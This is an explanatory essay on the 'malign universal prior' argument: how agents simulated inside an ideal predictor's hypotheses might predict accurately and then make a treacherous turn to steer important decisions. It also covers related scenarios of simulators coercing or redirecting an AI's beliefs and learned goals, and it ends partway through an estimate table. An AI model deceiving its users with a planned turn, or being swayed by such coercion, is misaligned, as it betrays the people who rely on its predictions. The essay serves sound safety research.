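# The malign universal prior and its extension to language models

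## How the universal prior predicts

The universal prior is a mathematical rule for predicting data. It gives every possible computer program a weight, larger for shorter programs, and forecasts using the programs that match the data so far. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a predictor following this rule might give much of its weight to programs containing goal-directed beings, who would shape its forecasts for their own ends. His argument concerned an ideal predictor that nobody can build, but by 2022 several writers were asking whether language models could also contain agents that steer their predictions.

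### Programs and their weights

A program here is a finite string of binary digits that a machine reads as instructions. The machine is the one Alan Turing introduced in 1936. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes it, the machine has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed set of rules for what to do next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

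Most Turing machines do a single job. A universal Turing machine can do the job of any other, given a coded description of that machine. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be an example. There are infinitely many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. For now, we will use a single, fixed universal machine.

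A program's description length is the number of bits in it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while the shortest program for the random digits has to contain every digit. A string's Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of how simple it is, is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

Now imagine writing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. The chance that the first ten tosses spell out one particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves the chance. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that a program written in this way prints x, perhaps with more output after it:

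M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only programs with no unused bits at the end, so that it doesn't count the same program again with extra bits added. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Solomonoff induction means using this prior to predict and updating it as data arrive. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Occam's preference for the simplest.

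The coin tosses generate the program rather than the data, and this matters for prediction. If the data themselves were coin tosses, a run of a thousand zeros would have probability 2^(−1000) and offer no clue about the next digit. But if some 60-bit program prints zeros forever, the universal prior gives the same run a probability of at least 2^(−60), which is 2^940 times larger. According to Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, prediction is possible because we assume a random description of the world, whereas a sceptic assumes a random history.

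### Prediction by elimination

Each program in the sum either printed the observed string or did not, so updating only removes programs. Each new digit eliminates every program that printed the other digit. The remaining programs keep their weights, and their shares of the total grow only because the total shrinks. The prediction for the next digit comes from comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

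Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs still fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 0 next. The other is 13 bits long and prints 1 next. These lengths are invented for the example.

The 10-bit program has weight 2^(−10), or 8/8,192, and the 13-bit program has weight 2^(−13), or 1/8,192. The shorter program therefore has 8/9 of the surviving weight, and the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 89%. The ratio is 8 to 1 because, of the 8,192 possible strings of 13 bits, eight begin with the 10-bit program (the last three bits can be anything) and only one is the 13-bit program.

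If the next digit is 0, the longer program is ruled out. If it is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight, even though it started with so little.

Because the prior is a sum over programs, several long programs can carry as much weight as one short one. In the example, eight different 13-bit programs that all print 1 next would together match the single 10-bit program. If the two original programs had agreed on the first million digits and differed only on the next, their shares would still be 8/9 and 1/9. A long record of correct predictions rules out programs that got something wrong, but it doesn't change the relative weight of two programs that have both been right all along.

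A program whose output changes pattern late is usually longer than one whose output never changes, because it has to contain, in some form, the point at which to change. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the universal prior gives a zero a slightly higher chance after 1,000,000 ones in a row than after 982,093, though the chance is negligible in both cases. A million has a shorter description than 982,093, so "ones until a million, then a zero" is a shorter program.

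Many presentations replace programs that print definite digits with hypotheses that assign probabilities to them. A program is either kept or crossed off, but a hypothesis that gave 90% to the digit that came up keeps nine-tenths of its weight, and one that gave it 10% keeps a tenth. The forecast is the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by what each has left. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. In both, with enough data, the forecasts converge on the truth for any process a computer could simulate, which is why theorists treat the method as an ideal.

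### Running time, choice of machine and computability

A program's weight in the formula doesn't depend on how long it runs. A program that finishes in a second gets the same weight as one that needs longer than the age of the universe, if they have the same number of bits. Mark Xu's 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* shows how odd this notion of simplicity is with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole Earth, and a third the entire universe from its beginning, reading off what that person types.

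The third requires far more computation. It might still be the shortest, because the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to write down than the present state of a planet, let alone of a room with a person in it. But it also needs bits to locate the right person inside the simulation, and Xu expects this to take many. Nobody has worked out the lengths. Still, the example shows that brute-force simulation on a cosmic scale is a serious candidate under this prior, though any practical method would rule it out immediately.

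The universal prior does not penalize programs for long running times, but some variants of it do. Levin complexity, for instance, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time has about the same effect as making the program one bit longer.

The choice of machine is more disputed. It can reverse a prediction made from the same data. In the earlier example, the program that prints 0 next is 10 bits long and the program that prints 1 next is 13, so the predictor is 89% confident of a 0. On a different universal machine, those programs might take 15 and 11 bits. The second program would then be four bits shorter than the first and hold 16/17 of the weight, making the predictor 94% confident of a 1.

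Such reversals have a limit, because any universal machine can run another machine's programs through an interpreter, which is itself a program of fixed length. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the shortest program for any data is at most 500 bits longer on the new machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

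Ignoring additive constants is more reasonable in theorems than in forecasts, because a constant difference of 500 bits corresponds to a 2^500 ratio of weights. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if one fixes a sequence and then picks two machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it "can be literally anything." Rathmanner and Hutter, who are much more favourable to the theory, concede the underlying fact that for any string, however complicated, there is a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints it. They regard such machines as pathological and want to admit only "natural" ones, meaning machines that have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But they acknowledge that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

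Their other reply is that the problem fades as data accumulate, and that a predictor could begin with the whole of scientific knowledge as its data. This helps in typical cases but not for every sequence, since Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either, because the weights on the machines must still be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) spreads weight over all universal machines, and the resulting class of priors is equivalent to the class one gets by picking machines singly. So "the" universal prior is a family of priors, one for each machine, and agents with short descriptions on one machine may have long ones on another.

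*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists this dependence as one of two well-known problems with the framework. The other is that no computer can calculate the prior. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a total whenever it prints the string in question. The total rises towards the right answer, but some programs run for a long time without printing anything. There is no general way to tell whether they ever will, so one never knows how much weight is still to come.

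No predictor that a computer can run will learn every sequence that a computer can generate. The argument for this goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence one digit at a time by running the predictor and then writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns this sequence, however long it goes on. Solomonoff induction does learn every sequence that a computer can generate, so no computer can run it. The predictors that people build to imitate it are approximations without that guarantee.

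### What a language model does instead

A GPT-style base model, named after OpenAI's GPT series, is a predictor that people actually run. It is a neural network, a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its data are text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

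The parameters start out random. During training, a procedure called gradient descent compares the network's output with the token that actually came next in a real text, calculates how a small change to each parameter would have raised that token's probability, and makes those changes. After many repetitions, the developers stop and fix the parameters. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A person gives it a prompt, and the model continues it.

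A language model seems to be a different kind of object. It is a single network of limited size with limited computation for each token, whereas Solomonoff induction has infinitely many programs and no time limit. The network also learns through small adjustments to its parameters, not by eliminating hypotheses one by one. Still, Lang sees an interesting analogy between random parameters in a network and random code in a universal machine, and the likeness might be quite close if gradient descent acts like the updating described above. Sterkenburg is sceptical. He observes that for any predictor a computer can run, one can choose a universal machine that makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, so calling it one explains very little. Whether trained networks resemble the ideal in the respects that matter here is an open question, and much of the later dispute depends on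 the answer.

### Agents among the hypotheses

Three terms from that dispute have special meanings. Suppose again that someone uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type. The intended hypothesis is the program they want to receive the most weight. It models the person, the keyboard and whatever else actually produces the text, then reports the result with no one tampering with it.

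In this literature, a consequentialist is any agent that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. The term is unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism. Humans are consequentialists in this sense, as members of an alien civilization would be. Since some short programs may simulate entire universes, the worry is that such agents could live inside a program and influence its output.

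A prior is malign when a large share of its weight lies with hypotheses whose predictions agents have chosen in order to influence whoever uses them. The agents need not wish the user harm, only want something that depends on the user's decisions. A malign prior can also be accurate. Agents who wanted to influence one important decision would have good reason to predict correctly until it came. Until then, their program and the intended hypothesis would both fit all the data, as the 13-bit and 10-bit programs did, and only their lengths would determine their shares of the weight.

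## The thought experiment: agents inside an ideal predictor's hypotheses

In Christiano's example, someone in 2020 builds a camera for an AI, records the camera's output as a string of bits, and uses the universal prior to predict the next bits. Large economic decisions depend on the predictions. The intended hypothesis is a program that models the physical world and reports what the camera records. Christiano thinks that programs containing a civilization whose members have chosen to imitate the camera probably carry more weight.

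### The cost of finding a camera

Like the program that simulates a universe to predict one person's typing, the intended program probably uses most of its length to locate the right spot. Fundamental physics doesn't single out cameras, so the program has to specify Earth among the planets, one sensor among everything on Earth, and a way to read that sensor as it moves. It would still be far shorter than any compressed version of the same data that existing software could produce. But Christiano thinks it is long enough that a shorter program could exist.

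*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Xu, uses an invented language called python^10 to show how a roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. In python^10, a programmer must type every letter and digit ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. Xu modelled the language on ordinary Python, which has a command called exec that runs quoted text as code. So the shortest way to write almost anything in python^10 is to type each letter of "exec" ten times and then put a normal Python program in quotation marks. For a program that prints "Hello, world!" this saves one character, and for longer programs it saves much more. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

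Xu applies this to the problem of predicting what a person will type. Besides simulating the room, the Earth or the whole universe, a program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and output what their simulation predicts. If the other universe has simpler laws, this program may be shorter, just as the program that uses exec is. But exec runs the quoted program faithfully, whereas the inhabitants might alter their simulation for their own purposes. Also, we can check the saving in python^10 by counting characters, but it is only a conjecture that the short programs include a simpler universe whose inhabitants would choose to simulate ours.

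### Agents that nobody wrote into the program

Christiano argues that a short program can contain scheming agents, even though agents are complicated, because the program only has to specify the laws of a universe in which they evolve. His examples include cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule. In the best known, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and how many of its neighbours are on. Very intricate patterns can grow from this rule.

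Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could run universes rich enough for life. Xu adds that evolution is a fairly simple regularity and seems likely to appear in many universes. Once life exists, some of it will pursue goals and expand, and if the program runs long enough, agents will control most of what it computes. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so a long run doesn't lower the program's weight. The intended hypothesis also has to specify a universe that supports life, because living things built the camera, so this requirement adds to the description length of both hypotheses.

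No one has given an example of a two-state universe that contains life. The general point that simple laws can produce agents is better supported than that guess, because our universe contains agents and its laws appear to be simple.

The agents also need a motive. A civilization that found its physics to be very simple could infer that short programs describe its universe, and that its own behaviour therefore affects the universal prior. If anyone elsewhere uses that prior to make decisions, the civilization could control those decisions by controlling the predictions. In one of Xu's examples, a user is deciding which program to write and run next. Agents who could influence that decision might get the user to write a program that creates them in the user's universe.

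Most civilizations may have no interest in this, but Christiano's argument requires only that a small fraction do. If one civilization in a thousand adopts the strategy, the strategy loses only a factor of a thousand in weight, and the weights being compared differ by much more than that.

### Choosing where to write and what to write

A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning events in that universe into a string of digits. The events that the rule reads are the output channel. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. We could control what this program prints by moving iron, but the program is long and has very little weight, so nobody has reason to try.

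The agents would look for shorter rules. Suppose their universe is a cellular automaton that began with a single active cell. "Read that cell" is one of the shortest rules, so they would try to control that cell. They can't see which rule is in use, and nobody outside signals them, but they can rank the possible rules by length, write the same message through many channels at once, and concentrate on the channels that are easy to control. They might need to give up only a few small regions of space. By contrast, the people who built the camera didn't consider how easily a program could read it. Whether the inhabitants of a universe can learn enough about its output rule to do any of this is disputed, and the answer affects every estimate of their weight.

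Next, the agents decide what to write. No method predicts well on all possible strings, but the agents only need to predict data that feed important decisions, and only for users whose version of the prior favours them. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so the agents can concentrate on users whose machine gives their universe a short program. The advantage they gain from this selection is called the anthropic update.

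The selection matters because it lets the agents' program leave out the camera's location, which the intended program has to specify. The agents' program specifies only a universe and an output channel. The agents find the camera themselves by simulating other universes, listing the data streams worth copying, and picking from that list. If one data stream in a quadrillion is worth copying, a random pick from the list is a quadrillion times more likely to land on the camera than a random pick from all data streams.

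An honest program could in principle use the same trick. It would search possible universes for data streams that feed important decisions and copy one without ever falsifying it. Christiano objected in 2016 that this program would need to contain a definition of the universal prior written in the prior's own programming language, and he expected that definition to be much longer than the laws of a simple universe. The agents can work out the definition for themselves, so their program doesn't need to include it. The argument depends heavily on Christiano's expectation, which is an intuition about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

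### The turn

In the last step, the treacherous turn, the agents use their influence. They predict the camera's output accurately until the user faces a decision the agents care about, then send a false prediction that makes the user choose as they wish. Christiano expects some civilizations to predict honestly forever, but he thinks most would have some agenda. The real data will contradict a false prediction and eliminate the program, so the agents have reason to save it for a decision important enough to justify that loss.

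Let S be the string the camera will produce, and let S′ be a string that matches S up to the important decision and then differs. S′ has no natural source, so its shortest description may well be a program containing agents who chose to print it. In that case, the agents have made S′ more probable than it would otherwise be. This much is plausible for some strings, given how many strings and programs there are.

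But it doesn't make S′ nearly as probable as S. For the prior to be malign, the agents' programs must rival or outweigh the intended program on the kind of data people would use. Xu calls the argument closer to an existence claim than a universal one, because a single simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough. That universe must still be simple compared with every other program that predicts the same data equally well, which is a demanding condition.

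### Does the agents' share only grow?

Christiano also gave a mathematical reason to expect the agents to do well. Call the universal prior p. Let q be the distribution of all the data streams that people feed into p when making important decisions, with the more important ones counting for more. The agents try to produce strings in the proportions given by q. Each time data arrive, their share of the weight is multiplied by the probability they gave the data, divided by the probability that the prior as a whole gave them. For a string x, the change in the logarithm of their share is therefore:

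log q(x) − log p(x)

When x is drawn from q, the average of this quantity is never negative. This follows from the standard result that no other distribution gives data from q a higher average log-probability than q does. So, averaged over all important uses of the prior, the logarithm of the agents' share does not fall.

The result is correct but settles little, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a predictor might receive any of 1,000 data streams, ten of which are used to make important decisions. Each stream has its own intended hypothesis with a weight of 1. The agents have a total weight of 1, which they divide equally among the ten important streams. They therefore start with 1/1,001 of all the weight, or about 0.1%.

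Now data arrive from one of the ten streams, enough to rule out the other 999. The intended hypothesis for this stream keeps its weight of 1, and the agents keep the tenth of their weight that they put on it. Their share has grown about ninetyfold, to 0.1/1.1 or about 9%, as the result suggests it should, but the intended hypothesis still has ten times their weight.

The agents' share of the prior grew because hypotheses about other streams were eliminated, and nobody was using most of those streams for anything important. Relative to the correct intended hypothesis, the agents fell from equal weight to a tenth of its weight. The average doesn't show this because it compares the agents with the whole prior. No single intended hypothesis does well across all ten streams, but each user needs only one that does well on their own stream.

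Averaging also hides differences between users, because those with simple data could be safe while others are not. If one of the ten important streams had an unusually simple source, giving its intended hypothesis a weight of 2,000, the agents' share for that user would fall from about 0.03% to 0.005%.

The argument also assumes that the agents can reproduce q. Real data contain many historical details, and a civilization that gets some of them wrong will lose weight to a program that gets them right. Christiano has acknowledged that exact simulations of history might be very useful for prediction but require a lot of computation, and that the prior might therefore be harmless once updated on real data.

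### The story from the inside

In 2021 Christiano retold the argument as a story about our distant descendants. They have lived for an extremely long time, spread through the universe and worked out all of fundamental physics, which a Turing machine with 22 states can describe. They have also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations and studied how each might define a universal prior. Perhaps one in a million of these civilizations bases its prior on something like Turing machines.

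These descendants see Turing machines as something that certain civilizations invent while doing computer science, not as especially beautiful or deep. So a universe that happens to be a tiny Turing machine looks to them like the product of someone's definition of a universal prior. The evidence isn't decisive, but it is enough for them to spend a very small fraction of their resources on influencing whoever defined it. They could also make the attempt with only 1% probability, which would reduce their weight by only a factor of a hundred.

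They study which output rules they might control. Most are useless, because they began printing long ago or read things that nobody can change. Others begin only under conditions that have never occurred naturally, so the descendants run physics experiments at energies never before reached in the universe, in case some rule reads the results. They also build enormous structures and huge numbers of cameras. They encode the data streams of important decisions in all of these, but never find out whether any of it worked.

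The story makes the agents' motives and methods easier to imagine. It also shows how many things have to go right. The civilization must survive, complete its physics, draw an unusual inference from it, and care enough to act. Christiano thinks each of these requirements lowers the agents' weight only modestly, while their hypothesis needs far fewer bits to specify the camera's address.

It is also unclear what it means for these civilizations to have "influence", because no one runs or could run all the programs in the universal prior. Christiano has in mind a predictor that reasons about what the prior would predict, and so reasons about such civilizations without simulating them. Their choices can have an effect only if they correspond closely enough to what the predictor expects them to choose. Christiano expected this to be many people's main point of disagreement with him. He considered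 the argument more robust if the predictor simulates parts of a civilization's early history to check whether it commits to manipulating the prior. A civilization that might be in such a simulation would have an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment.

### Objections and replies

The "ones until a million, then a zero" program is longer than the program that prints ones forever. By the same logic, a program that predicts accurately and then switches to false predictions should be longer than one that is always accurate, so the always-accurate programs should dominate. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe, and the agents who arise there work out the plan to switch, so the plan adds no length. This is correct, but whether the agents' program is shorter than the intended one still depends on the savings described above.

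Xu doubts that there would be much competition between civilizations. Weight falls so steeply with program length that the simplest civilization may dominate any given version of the prior, and different values lead civilizations to care about different decisions. If many civilizations did want different things from the same decision, each might expect the others to cancel out its influence and not try. But even a hundred equally simple civilizations could take turns by lottery, each exerting influence with a probability of 1%. They might also form a joint plan through acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each do their part because they can predict that the others will do the same.

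Christiano's own reply does not assume that civilizations cooperate. If only a few manipulate the prior, those few gain a great deal of influence, which gives others a reason to start. Others keep joining until each would gain little influence, and by then manipulators hold most of the weight. The user's forecasts then come mostly from agents with agendas, whether or not those agendas balance.

The amount of computation required is a harder problem. The universal prior doesn't penalize hypotheses for long running times, but a civilization with finite resources has to consider how much computation it uses. To influence a decision, the agents have to search possible universes for people who use the prior, find out what data they are using, and compute the right continuation. They might prefer to use those resources on things they value at home. Xu answers that the computation required is roughly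 fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. A civilization in a universe with more computing power could simulate those with less, using only a small share of its resources.

Nostalgebraist's post *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* presents a later version of this objection. Someone who uses the universal prior must have enormous computing power, since the prior involves running every program, and the agents live inside one of those programs. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control its result takes less computing power than using it. A reply in the same discussion points out that such gaps are common, because most problems have algorithms of very different efficiency, and the agents only need one more efficient than the user's. This reply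 is fair for most practical predictors, but it is less clear what it means for the exact universal prior, which no algorithm can compute.

The simplest output channels may also all be outside the agents' control. In the Game of Life, a very short rule might read one cell from the first moment onwards, but agents appear only much later, after the rule has already output a long string they could not influence. In our universe, most places are too far away for us ever to reach.

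According to Xu, Christiano responds that the intended hypothesis has the same problem, because it must also start reading at a particular late time, when the camera is switched on, and from a particular place. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so "start after this enormous number of steps" takes few bits to specify. A rule could also wait for a pattern that would never occur naturally, which would give the agents as long as they liked to prepare. Xu also considers channels that change too fast for any machine to control. The agents could compute their message in advance and broadcast it later or, if physics prevents that, use the simplest channel they can control.

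However, pointing out that both sides face the same trouble doesn't answer the objection. Specifying where and how to read the data accounts for nearly all the length of the intended program, so the agents' program would have no advantage if it needed an equally long specification. The argument therefore depends on the agents needing a shorter one, because they can pick the least awkward channel in their universe and, unlike the intended program, can find important data by searching. The objection fails only if the difference in length is as large as Christiano supposes.

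Finally, the agents need someone to influence. If every civilization that discovers the universal prior also discovers that it is malign, none will use it for important decisions, and the agents will gain nothing by manipulating it. Xu notes that this could break down if some civilization had so much computing power that it began using a close approximation of the prior as soon as it thought of the idea. He also considers whether users could defend themselves by letting very precise historical data determine the choice of universal machine. This would hinder only agents who lacked the computing power to reproduce that history. They wouldn't know which version of the prior to aim at, and would lose much of the anthropic update.

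### Earlier versions, and an attack on goals

The mechanism is older than Christiano's 2016 post. Rolf Nelson's *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007) used it with the roles reversed, making humans the simulators and a dangerous AI the target. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which predicts much as Solomonoff induction does and picks actions to maximize its reward. Nelson considered a version with limits on program length and running time.

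In his puzzle, Alice can build a friendly AI, while Bob will try to build one but will build AIXI by mistake. Nobody else knows which of them is competent, and a coin toss decides who gets to build their AI. Alice announces beforehand that if she wins, her friendly AI will run AIXI in a simulation, with exactly the inputs it would have received had Bob won, and will cut off AIXI's reward unless AIXI treats people well.

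AIXI then has the same evidence in both cases, and has to compare two programs that differ mainly in how they locate its inputs. One might specify the first powerful AI ever to exist, and the other the second. These descriptions are about equally long, so AIXI can't dismiss the possibility that it is in a simulation. Nelson assumed that treating people well would reduce its reward by only a thousandth. It should therefore treat them well if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is more than about one in a thousand. The scheme depends on AIXI being able to predict what Alice's AI would do.

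*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discussed related dangers in using measures of simplicity to specify a person mathematically. A general account had appeared by March 2016 in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a wiki page edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. It describes a superintelligence that simulates so many copies of an AI that the AI can't tell whether it is one of them. The superintelligence can then change what the AI believes about its surroundings, including who its programmers are. The page credits the observation to Christiano and an earlier, less general version to Nelson. In the comments, Christiano declined to have the problem named after him, saying that others had probably seen it first.

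A comment in the same discussion distinguishes a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few errors because it suspects it is in a simulation, and people correct them. This limits the damage unless a few errors can be catastrophic, which is possible because every copy of the predictor might make the same error at once. In the severe form, the AI is so convinced it is in a simulation that it makes tens of thousands of errors before it changes its mind. The comment classes this as a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly expected to be in a simulation a hundred times should learn to stop expecting it.

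A later forum exchange about Christiano's argument extended the threat from an AI's forecasts to its goals. In the scenario, an alien superintelligence called Mu has strong reasons to simulate an AI on Earth that is still learning what to want by watching people. Mu could fill its simulations with "mumans", who look human and behave like humans while the AI is learning, but have Mu's values. If the AI thinks it is probably in one of these simulations, it may conclude that the people it is watching want what Mu wants.

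An AI that already knew its goals could reason that its choices matter far more outside the simulation than inside, and act as if it were outside. An AI that is still learning its goals can't easily do this, because it doesn't yet know what matters. To make it disregard every hypothesis in which it is being simulated, its designers would need a precise formal definition of which programs count as simulations by someone with an agenda, and it is unclear how to write one.

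## Estimates of how much weight the agents would have

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so we can express any ratio of weights in bits. A factor of a thousand is about 10 bits, a factor of a million about 20, and a factor of a billion about 30. If the agents' program were 20 bits shorter than the intended one, it would start with about a million times the weight, and that ratio would stay the same as long as both programs predicted correctly.

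In 2016 Christiano guessed that, among programs that do something interesting, agents trying to control the prior hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits. A forum user called interstice later guessed that the intended program needs more than 10,000 bits, with only a few hundred for the laws of physics and the rest to specify where and when the data arise, how to read them, and which branch of quantum history we are in. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents split their weight among all the data streams they want to copy. Still, the gap helps explain why Christiano thought the agents would easily outweigh the intended program.

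### A universe in sixteen bytes

Xu makes a more detailed count in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the Game of Life as an example of a universe that might contain agents. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code have written the game in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte version because agents can choose which users to target. He allows 8 bytes (64 bits) for a starting pattern, enough to set every cell in an 8-by-8 square, and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

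The estimate for the starting pattern is the least certain of these figures. Xu notes that the smallest Game of Life pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a related game called HighLife. Neither is close to intelligent life, and nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to it. Christiano thinks a prior based on Turing machines would be very unlikely to favour the Game of Life as a physics. The choice of language matters even more. The 6-byte and 96-byte versions differ by 720 bits, so a user whose machine resembled the second language would give this universe 2^720 times less weight.

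Xu then estimates how much information a user would have when making an important decision. The user's data would show that they exist, have discovered the universal prior, have chosen a particular machine, and are using it for something that matters. He thinks this comes to at least a million bytes, and that any program that still fits the data must be at least that long. Describing the agents' universe takes at most 1,000 of those bytes, and nearly all the rest could specify details that make its inhabitants care about this decision.

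But a million bytes of data don't require a million-byte program, just as a thousand 9s don't require a program with a thousand digits in it. The 10,000 bits that interstice suggested for the intended program are only 1,250 bytes, not much more than the top of Xu's range for the agents. If some of the data are truly random, no program can compress that part, and the agents have to reproduce it just as the intended program does. Xu admits that his reasoning may be partly circular. His figures make the agents' program look short compared with the raw data, but it has to outweigh the intended program, which is also much shorter than the raw data.

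### What the agents gain by choosing targets

The anthropic update comes from two restrictions. The agents copy only data used in important decisions (which interstice called the "importance update"), and they favour users whose machine makes the agents' universe simple (the "lexical update").

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, so the lexical update is worth 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important, which adds 10 bits. Christiano's example of one important data stream in a quadrillion would add about 50 bits instead of 10, though he didn't defend the figure.

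In January 2020, interstice argued that the lexical update might provide no gain. Suppose our universe is simple on machine A, but we base our prior on machine B. The agents with the most weight in our prior live in universes that are simple on B. They would mostly want to influence other universes that are simple on B, and ours may not be one of them. Making them care about ours would take as many bits as describing A on B, and interstice expected this to cancel the gain on average.

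Christiano replied that the same mismatch lengthens the intended program, which also has to describe our universe on machine B. After redoing the calculation, interstice agreed. An honest program that searched for important decisions like ours would need descriptions of both machines. The agents need the equivalent of A's description, to make them care about universes like ours, but they can infer B because their own physics is simple on it. So they save the length of B's description written in B's own language. Xu's estimate of 20 to 30 bits is in effect a guess at this saving. If such descriptions are as long as Christiano expects, the saving is larger.

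Users would take the lexical update away from the agents by randomizing their choice of machine. Suppose a user picks one of a million machines, using historical data so precise that the agents can't predict the result. The chance that the user picks the machine that favours a given civilization is then one in a million, so this user is worth a million times less to that civilization than someone certain to use that machine. This reduces the agents' weight by 20 bits without affecting the intended program's weight.

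Xu notes that this defence also assumes that civilizations in different universes can't coordinate, for instance by agreeing that each will target the user in case its own machine is picked. Even without coordination, randomizing doesn't remove the importance update, which is 10 bits by Xu's figures and 50 in Christiano's example.

### Can the agents control the output?

These savings count only if the agents can get their message into the output. In June 2018 a forum user called X4vier posted what they called weak arguments against the prior being malign. One was that the agents might need an output rule as long as the one the intended program needs. X4vier accepted Christiano's reply that agents can choose the least awkward channel and the most important data.

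X4vier had also doubted that the influence would be worth the computation. Christiano thought the civilizations would have enough resources for the calculations, and added that even an obstacle that stops 90% of civilizations need not matter much. Such an obstacle would reduce the agents' weight by only 3.3 bits. Ten independent obstacles of that size, though, would reduce it by 33 bits, more than Xu's whole lexical update.

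In 2021 the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen raised a deeper objection. He pictured each program as a Turing machine that simulates a universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The machine can never read the output tape, so the universe's inhabitants can't observe what is written there. They can't deduce it from their physics either, because for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine with the same physics writes a 0.

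Cohen illustrated this with a machine that has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. It can be in 80 different situations, and in each it might write a 0, a 1, or nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, and the inhabitants have no reason to favour one over another. However intelligent they were, their chance of guessing the whole rule correctly would be 1 in 3^80, a penalty of 127 bits. He thought agents who built a beacon in some special-looking place would be acting on superstition.

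Christiano answered that none of those 3^80 rules reads a camera either. Reading a camera would take many extra states, so he compared all the ways of adding an output rule to a given physics, most of which produce garbage. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of them read one particular camera on Earth, and that a fraction 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The agents would then have a 400-bit advantage over the camera without learning which rule was in use.

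He also gave the example of the Game of Life, where a file on a hard drive would be scattered across a huge number of cells in a way that made sense only to the drive's designers. Agents could write the same data into a single cell, one step after another. They might get the code wrong, for instance by using one kind of photon for 1 and another for 0 when the rule reads them the other way round. Every bit of the output would then be wrong, so the first observation would eliminate that program. The agents would lose some weight but wouldn't accidentally promote the wrong prediction.

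This answers the claim that control is impossible, because the agents need only be easier to read than a camera that nobody designed for the purpose. It doesn't show how much easier they would be. Christiano acknowledged that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier, when the universe contains fewer interesting things for a rule to read, but he thought the effect was small. Cohen later conceded that writing a particular long string somewhere in a universe makes that string slightly more likely to appear in the output, but he still thought this gave the agents very little control.

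### Cohen's estimates

Cohen also thought Christiano was comparing the agents with the wrong alternative. The agents spread their weight over every important data stream, so any one camera gets only a small share. A benign program that searched for the same streams would give the camera the same share. The camera's location therefore adds the same number of bits to both, so it cancels out. The comparison then depends on whether it takes more bits to get agents who make the anthropic update or to write the update directly into a program.

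Christiano accepted much of this. He wrote that if a channel that agents control is easier to specify than an important prediction, the agents control every important prediction. If the channel is harder to specify, they control at most a tiny fraction of these predictions, unless the two are very close in difficulty.

Cohen then estimated each part in bits:

| Requirement | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
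| Agents emerge in the simulated universe | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet started its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96** | |
| **A program that makes the anthropic update directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

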